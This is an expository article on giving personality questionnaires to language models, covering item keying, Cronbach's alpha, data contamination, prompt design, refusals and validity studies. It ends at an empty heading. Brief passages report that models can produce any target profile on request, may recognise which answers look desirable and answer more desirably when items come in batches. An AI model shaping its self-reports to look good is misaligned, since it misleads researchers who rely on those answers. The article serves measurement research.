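# Self-report personality tests for language models and their limits

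## What a self-report personality test is and why language models are given one

A self-report personality test is a questionnaire in which people rate short statements, such as "I am the life of the party", by how far they agree with them or how accurately the statements describe them. Psychologists call each statement a self-report item and the questionnaire an inventory. The ratings combine into scores for a few broad traits. Since about 2022, researchers have also given these inventories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have treated the scores as descriptions of the models. Whether the scores describe the models accurately depends partly on what psychologists built the tests to do and why anyone trusts them for people.

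### Five traits and two inventories

Most personality research today describes people on five traits, called the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and imagination. Conscientiousness covers self-control, diligence and attention to detail. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers kindness, trust and willingness to cooperate. Neuroticism is proneness to anxiety, irritability and low mood. Each trait is measured on a continuous scale, so the tests do not sort people into types.

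The five traits came from the study of words. According to the lexical hypothesis, which goes back to Francis Galton in 1884, the characteristics that matter to a group of people end up in its language, and the most important ones become single words. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled 4,504 English adjectives for lasting traits. Later psychologists shortened the list and collected ratings of people on the remaining words. They then analyzed the ratings with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for the correlations among many variables. If people rated high on "hard-working" also tend to be rated high on "prepared" and low on "messy", the three words belong on one factor. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal derived five such factors from ratings that US Air Force officers gave each other, and Lewis Goldberg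 coined the name "Big Five" in 1981.

These factors describe differences between people. "Hard-working" and "prepared" correlate across a group, but the correlation has no meaning for one person alone. Anyone who gives the test to a language model therefore has to decide what to use as the group.

Studies of language models repeatedly use two inventories, the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the IPIP-NEO. Oliver John and colleagues wrote the BFI in 1991. It has 44 short statements built around trait adjectives, in keeping with the lexical approach. The IPIP-NEO is a substitute for a commercial test, Paul Costa and Robert McCrae's Revised NEO Personality Inventory, which divides each of the five traits into six narrower facets. The IPIP-NEO takes its 300 items, 60 for each trait, from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), which Goldberg created as a free, public-domain alternative from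 which researchers can assemble their own scales. A shorter version has 120 items. *A multivariate analysis of the relationships among the Big Five personality traits* lists other Big Five tests, which range from about ten items to the 240 of the Revised NEO.

### From a rating to a trait score

Every BFI item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who ...". The respondent, a person or a language model, picks a number from 1 ("disagree strongly") through 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 5 ("agree strongly"). The IPIP-NEO also uses a five-point scale, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

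On an extraversion scale, agreeing with the forward-keyed item "Is outgoing, sociable" raises the score, and agreeing with the reverse-keyed item "Is reserved" lowers it. The scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed rating from 6, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4, and then averages all of the trait's items to get a score between 1 and 5. A respondent who rates "outgoing" 4 and "reserved" 2 has two scored values of 4, which average to an extraversion score of 4.0.

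Now suppose that a respondent answers 5 to both. The scored values are 5 and 1, and the average is 3.0, the middle of the scale. A respondent with no particular leaning, who answers 3 to both, gets the same average. It is therefore useful to keep the individual ratings, because the average alone does not distinguish a moderate self-description from a contradictory one. Reverse-keyed items are meant to prevent a habit of agreeing from producing a high trait score, but they work only if the inventory has enough of them for each trait.

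### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Reliability is the consistency of a test's measurements. It can mean consistency over time, where the same respondent gets about the same score on a second occasion. It can also mean consistency across items: do all the items for extraversion rise and fall together from one respondent to the next? The usual index of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, named after the American psychometrician Lee Cronbach:

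$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item *i* across respondents, and σ_X² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. If the items are strongly positively correlated, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum and alpha approaches 1.

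An invented example has four respondents and three extraversion items, the third of them reverse-keyed and already turned around:

| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 (reversed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or 0.93. If the scorer forgets to reverse the third item, its values become 1, 3, 4 and 4. The item variances stay the same, but the variance of the totals falls to 3.5 and alpha drops to −0.86. Alpha drops in the same way if respondents answer a reverse-keyed item as though it were forward-keyed.

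By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.70 is acceptable and one of 0.90 is excellent. But alpha tends to rise with the number of items. The full BFI averages about 0.83 across its five scales in people. *Personality Traits and Further Training*, a survey analysis, used a very short version with two or three items per trait, and its alphas ranged from 0.35 for agreeableness to 0.66 for extraversion. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, which tends to raise its alphas. Alpha also rises when something other than the trait, such as a wish to look good, pushes the answers in the same direction.

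Calculating alpha also requires respondents whose answers differ. A single model's fixed set of answers has no variance between respondents, so researchers cannot calculate alpha from them.

### Validity and factor structure

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable, because its error is consistent. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the trait it is supposed to measure. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) applies the standard criteria for human tests to language models and divides construct validity into three parts.

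Convergent validity means that the score correlates strongly with other measures of the same trait. For example, extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO should correlate strongly with those on the BFI. Discriminant validity means that the score correlates much less with measures of different things. A new depression test should correlate more strongly with an established depression inventory than with a test of English proficiency. Criterion validity means that the score correlates with something outside the inventory that theory links to the trait, as when conscientiousness scores correlate with job performance.

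Factor structure is the pattern of correlations that shows which items rise and fall together across respondents. The items in a Big Five inventory should fall into five groups, one for each trait. Alpha cannot establish this. If six items each have a variance of 10 and every pair has a covariance of 3 (covariance is the unstandardised form of correlation), alpha is 0.72. If the items instead form two clusters of three, with a covariance of 6 within each cluster and 1 between them, alpha is still 0.72, although the test now measures two things. Researchers therefore have to examine the structure separately, and the structure psychologists found in people may not appear in a model's answers.

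### What the tests predict about people

Good evidence supports the use of Big Five inventories with people. Researchers have found the same general five-factor structure in many cultures, and scores agree with evidence beyond self-report, such as ratings by acquaintances. Conscientiousness scores predict academic success and job performance, and neuroticism scores predict self-harm.

Predicting what a person will do on one occasion is much harder. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that correlations between traits and behaviour are at most about .30, starting a decades-long dispute. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) give a lower figure, citing Mischel among others for the claim that correlations with specific behaviours rarely exceed about .20. Some results for laboratory tasks are lower still. *Dispositional cognitive effort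 investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which self-control questionnaires correlated at only .10 with tasks meant to test self-control, though this may partly be because the tasks themselves are often unreliable. In *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences*, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at .09 to .10 with tests of remembering to do something when a cue appears.

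If people are split at the median on both a trait and a behaviour, and the two splits correlate at .20, then knowing someone's half on the trait lets one predict their half on the behaviour correctly 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. According to the prospective memory paper, a study needs 194 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .20, and 782 for one of .10. A null result from a few dozen respondents, human or model, is therefore weak evidence that a trait and a behaviour are unrelated.

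Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that even a correlation of .05, which explains very little about a single event, can matter as events accumulate. Studies of average behaviour support this. Across 15 studies in which people filled in a trait questionnaire and then reported several times a day on what they were doing, trait scores correlated between .42 and .56 with average behaviour. The same people supplied both the trait ratings and the reports, so some of the correlation may come from people describing themselves consistently.

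How closely the questions match the behaviour also matters. In *Prosociality and Personality*, the five traits together accounted for roughly 2 to 7 per cent of the variance in what people said they had done over two weeks to limit climate change. One likely reason, according to the paper, is that the personality items, unlike the behaviour items, had no time frame. When psychologists ask people what they intend to do in one specified situation, the answers correlate at about .47 with what they then do, according to the meta-analysis that Kocielnik and colleagues use as their benchmark. So if a language model's extraversion score barely predicts one behaviour, that doesn't by itself show that the score describes the model less well than a person's score describes the person.

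### Four facts about language models

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first train it to continue text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. They then train it on examples of requests and good answers, and usually on people's preferences between answers, to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. A base model given a questionnaire item continues the document, and the continuation may not be an answer.

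When the prompt ends where a rating should go, the model assigns a probability to each rating from "1" to "5". A researcher with access to these option probabilities can take the most probable option as the answer, or look at the whole distribution to see how close the second choice came.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the program picks from that distribution. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "5" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.1. At temperature 1, repeated runs will produce the three answers in those proportions. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and near zero every run returns "4". Repeated answers at a low temperature will therefore agree whatever the item is about, so their agreement reflects the setting as much as the model.

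The context is all the text the model is given as input when it answers, including instructions, any description of a character, earlier questions and its own earlier replies. A model can stay consistent with its last twenty ratings only if they are in the context, so in a new conversation someone has to add them again.

### How the tests reached language models

The first studies appeared in 2022 and 2023 and covered GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and its contemporaries. In their review of earlier work, Serapio-García and colleagues found only one published exploration of a model's personality. Its researchers gave GPT-3 a survey of human values and the HEXACO inventory, a relative of the Big Five tests with a sixth trait for honesty and humility. The answers were inconsistent, so the researchers doubted that they were valid. Researchers in this period improvised their methods. Some staged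 an interview between a fictitious scientist and participant, some rewrote the items as open-ended role-play, and several used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which academic personality researchers do not accept. Serapio-García and colleagues instead applied formal tests of reliability and validity, eventually to 18 models, including PaLM, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and their results are of historical interest.

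If language encodes the important personality traits, a model trained on an enormous amount of text should learn which trait words go together. This was a reason to expect meaningful results from giving language models personality tests. It is also a reason for caution, because a model could learn that "talkative" and "outgoing" belong together without being disposed to act in either way.

Researchers now also use these tests to compare the trait profiles of models from different developers. Designers who give a chatbot a character use them to check whether it shows the intended traits. Safety researchers are interested in detecting undesirable personalities, and Serapio-García and colleagues gave Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as the press described it in February 2023, as an example. A questionnaire takes far less work than a long series of behavioural trials, but it can replace them only if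 its scores predict what the model does.

Social scientists also want to use models in place of human participants. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic backgrounds of respondents to an American election survey and obtained political attitudes close to those of the corresponding groups. Argyle's team called the simulated people "silicon samples". Li and colleagues regard such samples as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a replacement for studies of real people.

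### The default model and the assigned character

These uses involve two questions. The first is what the default model, with no assigned character, is like. The second is whether a model can play a character described in a persona prompt, such as a shy and anxious accountant. Li and colleagues separate simulating people from assessing a model's own properties, and hold that the two need different standards of evidence.

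For the persona question, success means that the scores match the description, so the shy accountant should score low on extraversion and high on neuroticism. Doing this well shows that a model understands the description and the items, but it shows little about the model's own tendencies. The better a model is at taking on any profile, the less one profile can reveal about how it behaves when it isn't asked to play a character. Answering the default question requires evidence that a score stays stable when irrelevant details of the test change, and that it has some connection with what the model does in ordinary use.

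Studies often mix tests of a default model with tests of a model playing a persona, sometimes for statistical reasons. Alpha and the validity correlations require many respondents who differ, and a default model is a single respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues got their variation by telling each model to answer in a way that matched one of 50 short self-descriptions, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes". The descriptions don't ask for a level of any trait, but they do give the model a persona, so the resulting coefficients mainly describe a model writing as fifty different people. Kocielnik and colleagues ran separate versions of their study. In one, they held the persona constant and varied only technical settings, including temperature and the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). In the other, they assigned personas. A company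 that plans to release a chatbot in character needs results from tests with assigned personas, but these don't show what an uninstructed chatbot is like, which requires the first kind of test.

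## Choosing an inventory, asking the questions and scoring the answers

To get a personality score from a language model, researchers have to choose the items, write the prompt, turn the output into numbers and decide what to do when the model won't answer. Studies differ in each of these choices, so two that report "extraversion" for the same model may have measured it in quite different ways.

### The item sets

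The table compares seven sets of self-report items. Psychologists wrote the first five for people, and AI researchers made the last two for models.

| Item set | Items | Forward-keyed / reverse-keyed | Answer scale | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 44 | 28 / 16 | 1–5, agreement | Brief measure of the five traits |
| BFI-2 | 60 | 30 / 30 | 1–5, agreement | Revision of the BFI with 15 facets |
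| IPIP-50 | 50 | 5 / 5 for extraversion, 6 / 4 for agreeableness | 1–5, accuracy | Free, short measure of the five traits |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 120 | 65 / 55 | 1–5, accuracy | Thirty facets with four items each |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | 300 | Varies by facet | 1–5, accuracy | Thirty facets with ten items each |
| Machine Personality Inventory (MPI) | 120 or about 1,000 | 65 / 55 in the short version | A–E, accuracy | IPIP items reworded as "You ..." |
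| Model-written statements | 8,000 | About half and half | Yes or no | Testing models in bulk |

Keying balance matters most when a model gives the same answer to everything. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, introduced the MPI and gave its short version to six models. One of them, an early model called BART, scored 4.00 on extraversion and 2.17 on agreeableness, which looks like a sociable and rather unpleasant character. But all five of BART's scores are exactly what a respondent would get by choosing "very accurate" for every item. The short MPI has 18 forward-keyed and 6 reverse-keyed items for extraversion, and 7 and 17 for agreeableness, so uniform agreement produces a high score on one and a low score on the other. (These counts, and the totals in the table, follow from working backwards from BART's scores.)

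On the BFI, the same habit would give 3.5 for extraversion, 3.2 for agreeableness and 4.2 for openness. Openness would be highest because only two of its ten items are reverse-keyed, according to the scoring key on OUSHI's *Big Five Inventory*, a page in a Czech university's questionnaire collection. On the BFI-2 every trait would score exactly 3.0, which is a good reason to prefer it for models. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* provides the form and key free for research. The BFI-2 calls neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness". The IPIP-50 scores emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so a high score there corresponds to a low neuroticism score on the BFI.

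A longer inventory can score individual facets and is usually more reliable, but it needs more requests. The BFI and the IPIP-NEO differ in content as well as length. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the BFI may suit language models better because it relies on trait adjectives. The IPIP-NEO uses more concrete statements ("prefer variety to routine"), and the researchers regard it as the more demanding test and made it their main measure.

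A language model wrote the 8,000 yes/no statements for a 2022 project at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Having so many statements keeps sampling error small. But a yes/no answer can't express a moderate level of a trait, and thousands of similar statements add less information than their number suggests. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, found the statements' wording less varied than that of TRAIT, their own scenario test of the same size.

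### Items that assume a human life

Many items make sense only for someone with a body, possessions and acquaintances. The IPIP scoring keys include "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", and *The IPIP-NEO-60*, a short form by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, has "Leave a mess in my room". If a chatbot answers 4 to one of these items, the rating might reflect how a typical person answers, how the model would behave if it were a person, or a loose analogy with its own conversations.

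The instructions can be as awkward for a model as the items. On an IPIP form from Carnegie Mellon University, people describe themselves in comparison with others they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A person who answers "moderately accurate" to "Don't talk a lot" is making that comparison. A model has no obvious comparison group, but if a researcher removes the comparison, it is unclear how much talking counts as "a lot".

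A few items do apply to a model but measure the wrong thing. "Know the answers to many questions" is a reverse-keyed agreeableness item in the MPI, presumably because people who say this about themselves tend to be less modest. For a language model it is a statement about ability, so a model that answers the item accurately scores lower on agreeableness.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) object more generally in *Quantifying AI Psychology* that self-report questionnaires assume a respondent with agency, while a model's answers reflect the many characters in its training data. They still gave nine models the BFI, alongside other tests. The objection doesn't rule out using the scores to predict behaviour, but it does mean that ratings shouldn't be treated as the result of introspection.

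The lightest way to adapt a test is to change only the grammar, as the MPI does when it turns "Love to help others" into "You love to help others". *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine recent models, keeps the items and explains in the instructions how an AI should apply them to itself. The most thorough approach is to replace unsuitable items, ideally using expert ratings of which ones fit a model. Every change to the content makes comparison with human scores less secure, because the published averages and reliabilities were calculated from the original items. Even a slight change of wording can alter a model's answers. Losing the human norms hardly matters when models are compared only with each other, so dropping the items about parties and rooms seems sensible in that case. But the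 items have to stay unchanged to support a claim that a model is "more agreeable than the average person".

### Whether the model already knows the test

The items and scoring keys of the standard inventories are on public websites and in thousands of papers, so they are very likely in the training data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) used several tasks to measure 21 models' knowledge of four inventories, including the BFI.

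In the first task, the model had to reproduce an item from the name of the inventory and the item's number. The researchers then scored how close the model's text was in meaning to the real item, with 1 meaning identical. The average for the BFI was 0.36, hardly better than the 0.32 a general description of the trait would get, so most models could not recite the items. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, reached 0.67. In the second task, the researchers blanked out the most informative word in each item. GPT-5 restored it in 84 per cent of BFI items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 67 per cent, while the average was 34 per cent. These results are probably the study's best evidence of memorization, because the words "I see myself as someone who is ..." give little indication of which adjective comes next.

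Other tasks concerned the scoring. When asked which trait each BFI item measures, the models were nearly always right, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.96, where guessing would give 0.2. This doesn't require having seen the BFI, since anyone who knows what "extraversion" means can assign "is talkative" to it. The models also had to state how many points each answer option earns. Random guessing would produce an average error of 1.60 points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no errors, while Llama 3.1 405B had an average error of 2.25. That is close to the 2.4 that results from scoring every item in reverse, so the task also tests whether a model follows the instructions.

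Finally, the researchers named a target score and asked the models for the answer that would produce it. GPT-5 hit the target on every BFI item, and the average error over all models was 0.37 points, compared with 1.73 for random choice. So a current model can produce almost any BFI profile on request. The study doesn't show that models do this without being asked, and Han and colleagues leave open how contamination affects ordinary test results. But we can't assume that a model doesn't know which answer looks good.

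Paraphrasing the items would stop a model from reciting them from memory, but not from recognising the trait they measure. A less familiar inventory may help a little. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify the IPIP-NEO-300 items, it chose the right trait for only half of them, although it correctly identified whether an item described a high or a low level in 98 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence at most, because they were not testing for contamination and GPT-4 is an old model.

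Sometimes models are deliberately trained on test items. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) trained small modules to give three open models any desired Big Five profile, partly by teaching the models to answer BFI and IPIP-NEO-120 items to match that profile, using the published scoring keys. A high BFI score from such a model is not evidence of how it converses. Cho and colleagues therefore used other inventories for the evaluation, including the BFI-2. That is better than testing on the training items, but some overlap remains because the BFI-2 is a revision of the BFI and keeps some of its statements, such as "Is outgoing, sociable".

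### The parts of a prompt

A minimal prompt for one BFI item could look like this:

> Please rate how well the following statement describes the way you usually respond.
>
> Statement: "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable."
>
> Options: disagree strongly (1), disagree a little (2), neither agree nor disagree (3), agree a little (4), agree strongly (5).
>
> Reply with a single digit and nothing else.

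The first line is the instruction, which specifies whose point of view the model should take. Here the model is to describe its own usual responses, not a human character. Serapio-García and colleagues put their persona prompts before this instruction. Researchers testing a default model must omit the persona prompt, and should also omit, or at least report, any system prompt that gives the model a name or a manner.

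The statement comes next, and it is safest to keep its published wording. BFI items are fragments and need their opening phrase. IPIP items such as "Am the life of the party" need a subject, and researchers use both "I" and "You".

The scale labels the options and puts them in order. IPIP recommends five options scored from 1 to 5, so that means and variances can be compared with those in published studies. The MPI uses letters and lists the highest option first, so A means "very accurate" and earns 5 points on a forward-keyed item. A scoring program that assumes A is the lowest option will reverse the whole profile. Letters also have only an alphabetical order, whereas numbers are ordered by size.

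The last line sets the answer format. A single digit takes little compute to generate and is easy to process, but it leaves no way to answer that the statement doesn't apply. It is also unlike ordinary conversation, which can affect the results. Cho and colleagues assigned trait levels by prompt and tried to recover them with a questionnaire. Switching from single-digit answers to conversational questions raised the correlation between assigned and recovered levels from 0.78 to 0.93 with Llama-3-8B, but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.65 with OLMo-2-13B.

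### Getting a number out of the model

The simplest method is to let the model write an answer, then search that text for a rating. This works with every chatbot, including those available only through a company's interface, and it shows when a model refuses or objects. But the answer depends on the temperature. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0, Li, Huang and colleagues to 0.5 and Han and colleagues to 0.7, while Shao and colleagues kept each provider's default, so their results contain different amounts of random variation, apart from any real differences between models. Some recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Shao and colleagues left this mode off and limited the output to 32 tokens, which makes the test quick but may not match how people use the model.

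Serapio-García and colleagues used a second method for Google's PaLM models, where they had direct access to the option probabilities. They ranked the five possible continuations and recorded the most probable one. This gives the same result every time and doesn't require searching generated text for the answer. The probabilities also allow a finer score. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.15, "4" 0.45 and "5" 0.40, the top-ranked answer is 4, but the probability-weighted average is 4.25. A small change in the prompt could make 5 the top-ranked answer while barely changing the average.

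For the other models, they used constrained generation, in which a program blocks every output except the permitted options. This requires control over how the model generates text, but not access to the probabilities.

Ranking and constraining can mislead because they guarantee a valid answer even when the model would probably refuse. Suppose a model would begin a refusal with probability 0.90, and gives "3" a probability of 0.06 and "4" 0.03. Both methods could record a 3 that looks confident. Researchers who use them should check the total probability of the five options, or let the model respond freely to a sample of items to see whether it answers at all.

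### One item at a time or the whole questionnaire

Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item in a fresh context, as did Shao and colleagues, so neither the order of the items nor the model's earlier answers could affect a rating. Any consistency between the answers to "talkative" and "quiet" then comes from the model and the shared prompt. This method requires many requests. Serapio-García and colleagues used two inventories with 344 items in total and presented each item in 1,250 versions, which makes 430,000 prompts for one model.

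Presenting the whole questionnaire at once takes a single request and is closer to how people take the test, since they also remember their earlier answers. But a model with its earlier ratings in context may continue a pattern, whether that is a sensible self-description or a column of 4s. A long list of items also makes it obvious that this is a personality test. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (Cadei and Internò, 2025) cites a finding by Salecha and colleagues that models gave more socially desirable answers when questions came in larger batches.

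Researchers who want to know how a model rates each statement should, by default, present each one in a fresh context. If the whole questionnaire has to go into one prompt, the items should at least alternate between traits, as they do on the Carnegie Mellon form, and researchers should repeat the test in several random orders.

### Refusals and "not applicable"

Refusals used to be very common. Lee and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. On average, the models refused 54 per cent of BFI items when they could answer freely and 31 per cent when the items were multiple choice. The figures were 50 and 28 per cent for the IPIP-NEO, and 42 and 17 per cent for the yes/no statements.

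Models still fail to give valid answers to some items, though less often than before. Shao and colleagues sent items from seven questionnaires to nine models in April 2026 and found no valid answer for 13 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it was higher in English (17 per cent) than in Chinese (9 per cent). On the IPIP-50 it was 18 per cent, or about nine of the fifty items, and emotional stability had the highest rate of the five traits, at 27 per cent. The models answered almost every item on the questionnaires about social dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses, so they apparently reject objectionable statements more readily than they report whether they get stressed.

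These rates depend heavily on the procedure. Shao and colleagues repeated a request up to five times if the output was empty, a refusal or unusable, and kept the first valid answer. If a model refuses an item 80 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, it will refuse all five only 33 per cent of the time, and the dataset will contain a normal-looking rating the other 67 per cent. Anyone who uses retries should therefore report how often the first attempt failed.

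Shao and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of the nine models had produced a set of answers. From the gaps alone, the classifiers were right 67 to 78 per cent of the time, where chance is 11 per cent. The gaps are therefore not random, which is a problem for scoring. Researchers usually average the items that have answers, and Shao and colleagues did this even if only one item of a trait was left. Two models may then get extraversion scores based on different statements. Replacing a gap with a 3 is worse, because "this doesn't apply to me" is not a moderate level of the trait. It is better to set a minimum in advance, for example eight valid answers out of ten, to publish the number of gaps beside each score, and to compare models only on the items that all of them answered.

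### A scoring example

Here are invented ratings for six of the eight BFI extraversion items. Michigan Tech's *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* reprints the inventory with its scoring key.

| Item | Rating | Scored value |
|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | 4 | 4 |
| Is reserved (reverse-keyed) | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Generates a lot of enthusiasm | 5 | 5 |
| Tends to be quiet (reverse-keyed) | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
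| Has an assertive personality | 3 | 3 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | 4 | 4 |

The scored values add up to 25, so the extraversion score is 25/6, or 4.17. Without the recoding, the ratings would add up to 19 and the score would be 3.17.

The forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are worth averaging separately. The forward-keyed items average 4.0 and the recoded reverse-keyed ones 4.5, so both averages indicate that this respondent is fairly extraverted. If a respondent answers 4 to everything, the forward-keyed items average 4.0 and the recoded ones 2.0, a clear sign of inconsistent answers. But the overall score is 20/6, or 3.33, which looks like mild extraversion. It is above the midpoint only because there are four forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones. Giving the two averages equal weight produces a score of 3.0. This departs from the official scoring, so a study that does it should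 report both scores.

Some guides, including OUSHI's, add the scored values instead of averaging them. On the full BFI, extraversion sums range from 8 to 40 and openness sums from 10 to 50, so they aren't comparable until each is divided by its number of items. Other studies use a scale from 0 to 100. Subtracting 1 from the average, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100 converts it to this scale, so an average of 4.17 becomes 79.

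### What counts as one respondent

With people, one respondent is one person. With models there are at least three candidates, and the choice determines which statistics mean anything.

The study by Shao and colleagues has nine respondents if each model counts as one. Counting this way is natural when asking whether models that score higher on a trait also behave differently, but nine is far too few to detect the modest correlations typical of personality research. Adding more versions of the same model helps less than it seems, because they share much of their training.

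If each sampled run counts as one respondent, the number of respondents can be as large as the budget allows. The runs show how much the answers vary under one prompt and one temperature. If an extraversion score has a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, the standard error of the average is 0.09 after five runs and 0.02 after a hundred. But the extra precision applies only to that chatbot and that prompt. The runs are also useless for Cronbach's alpha if each item is asked in a fresh context. The random variation in each answer is then independent of the variation in the others, so the items are uncorrelated across runs and alpha will be close to zero however sensible the answers are.

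Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring consistency within a single respondent. They calculated the standard deviation of the scored values within each trait and compared it with the average from 619,150 people, which was about 1.0. A low value means the respondent answered all the items for a trait in a similar direction. They concluded that Alpaca and GPT-3.5 were as consistent as people. Their figures support this for Alpaca, with values from 0.87 to 1.08, but hardly for GPT-3.5, whose values ran from 1.22 to 1.76. The measure can also mislead, since a model that answers 3 to every item gets a perfect score of zero.

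A third option is to treat a model under one particular prompt as the respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 self-descriptions with different wordings of the instruction and the scale, and counted each of the 1,250 resulting versions as a respondent. Each combination is used for every item and every questionnaire, so the answers can vary together across prompts, as they do across people. Alpha and the validity correlations depend on this shared variation.

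## Testing reliability and validity with simulated respondents

The strongest evidence in favour of giving personality inventories to language models comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who released a preprint in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They tested the reliability and validity of answers from 18 models in the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families, then compared some of the scores with text the models wrote.

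### Turning one model into 1,250 respondents

The researchers created the 1,250 simulated respondents, or profiles, by combining each of 50 short self-descriptions from PersonaChat, a dialogue dataset, with five introductory phrases (such as "Thinking about the statement") and five wordings of the answer scale. Each profile answered 419 items: 300 from the IPIP-NEO, 44 from the BFI and 75 from other questionnaires.

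Most of the descriptions list jobs, hobbies and pets, but several come close to stating a trait. One character has depression and anxiety and doesn't go out much, another is "usually very shy", and a third says people notice how organized they are. There are also slightly fewer than 50 distinct characters, because a widow who wants to be a famous photographer appears twice in nearly the same words, and so does someone called Tom who likes Italian food.

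The significance tests wrongly treat the 25 rewordings of each description as 25 independent respondents. If the wording makes little difference, the effective number of respondents is closer to 50 than to 1,250. This hardly matters for the largest correlations, since with 50 respondents the 95 per cent confidence interval around .90 still runs from .83 to .94. But a weak correlation would have to reach about .28 to be significant with 50 respondents, compared with about .06 with 1,250.

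### Results by type of model

The table shows ten of the 18 models. Alpha is given for the IPIP-NEO as a range from the least to the most reliable trait. The convergent correlation is the average correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait, and the discriminant correlation is the average correlation between scores for different traits. The gap between the two is also an average.

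| Model | Alpha | Convergent | Discriminant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | .00 | .03 | −.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | .28 | .20 | .09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 to 0.85 | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | .80 | .39 | .42 |
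| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 to 0.95 | .81 | .38 | .43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | .90 | .42 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | .90 | .39 | .51 |

All six base models failed because their scores on the two inventories were practically unrelated, with average correlations between −.01 and .05. Llama 2 did no better with 70 billion parameters than with 7 billion, but the instruction-tuned version of the larger model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, reached .80. The method always yields a rating, so the base models still produced scores, but these had little to do with the profiles.

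Among instruction-tuned models, the results improved with size. The average convergent correlation for Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned version of PaLM, rose from .69 at 8 billion parameters to .87 at 62 billion and .90 at 540 billion. Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the smallest tuned models, reached only .28.

Serapio-García and colleagues required values of at least 0.70 on alpha and two other reliability indices. One of these, McDonald's omega, estimates how far the items reflect a single underlying factor. Using several indices was worthwhile because they could disagree. For conscientiousness, PaLM 62B had an omega close to 1.00 but an alpha of −0.55. This could happen if a respondent's ratings move up and down together regardless of how the items are keyed.

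The highest alphas overstate how consistently the models answered, because alpha rises with the number of items. With 60 items per trait, an alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation between items of only about .35. Eight items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.81, close to the BFI's average in people. The best models therefore answered about as consistently as people do, which is still a good result.

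### The discriminant check

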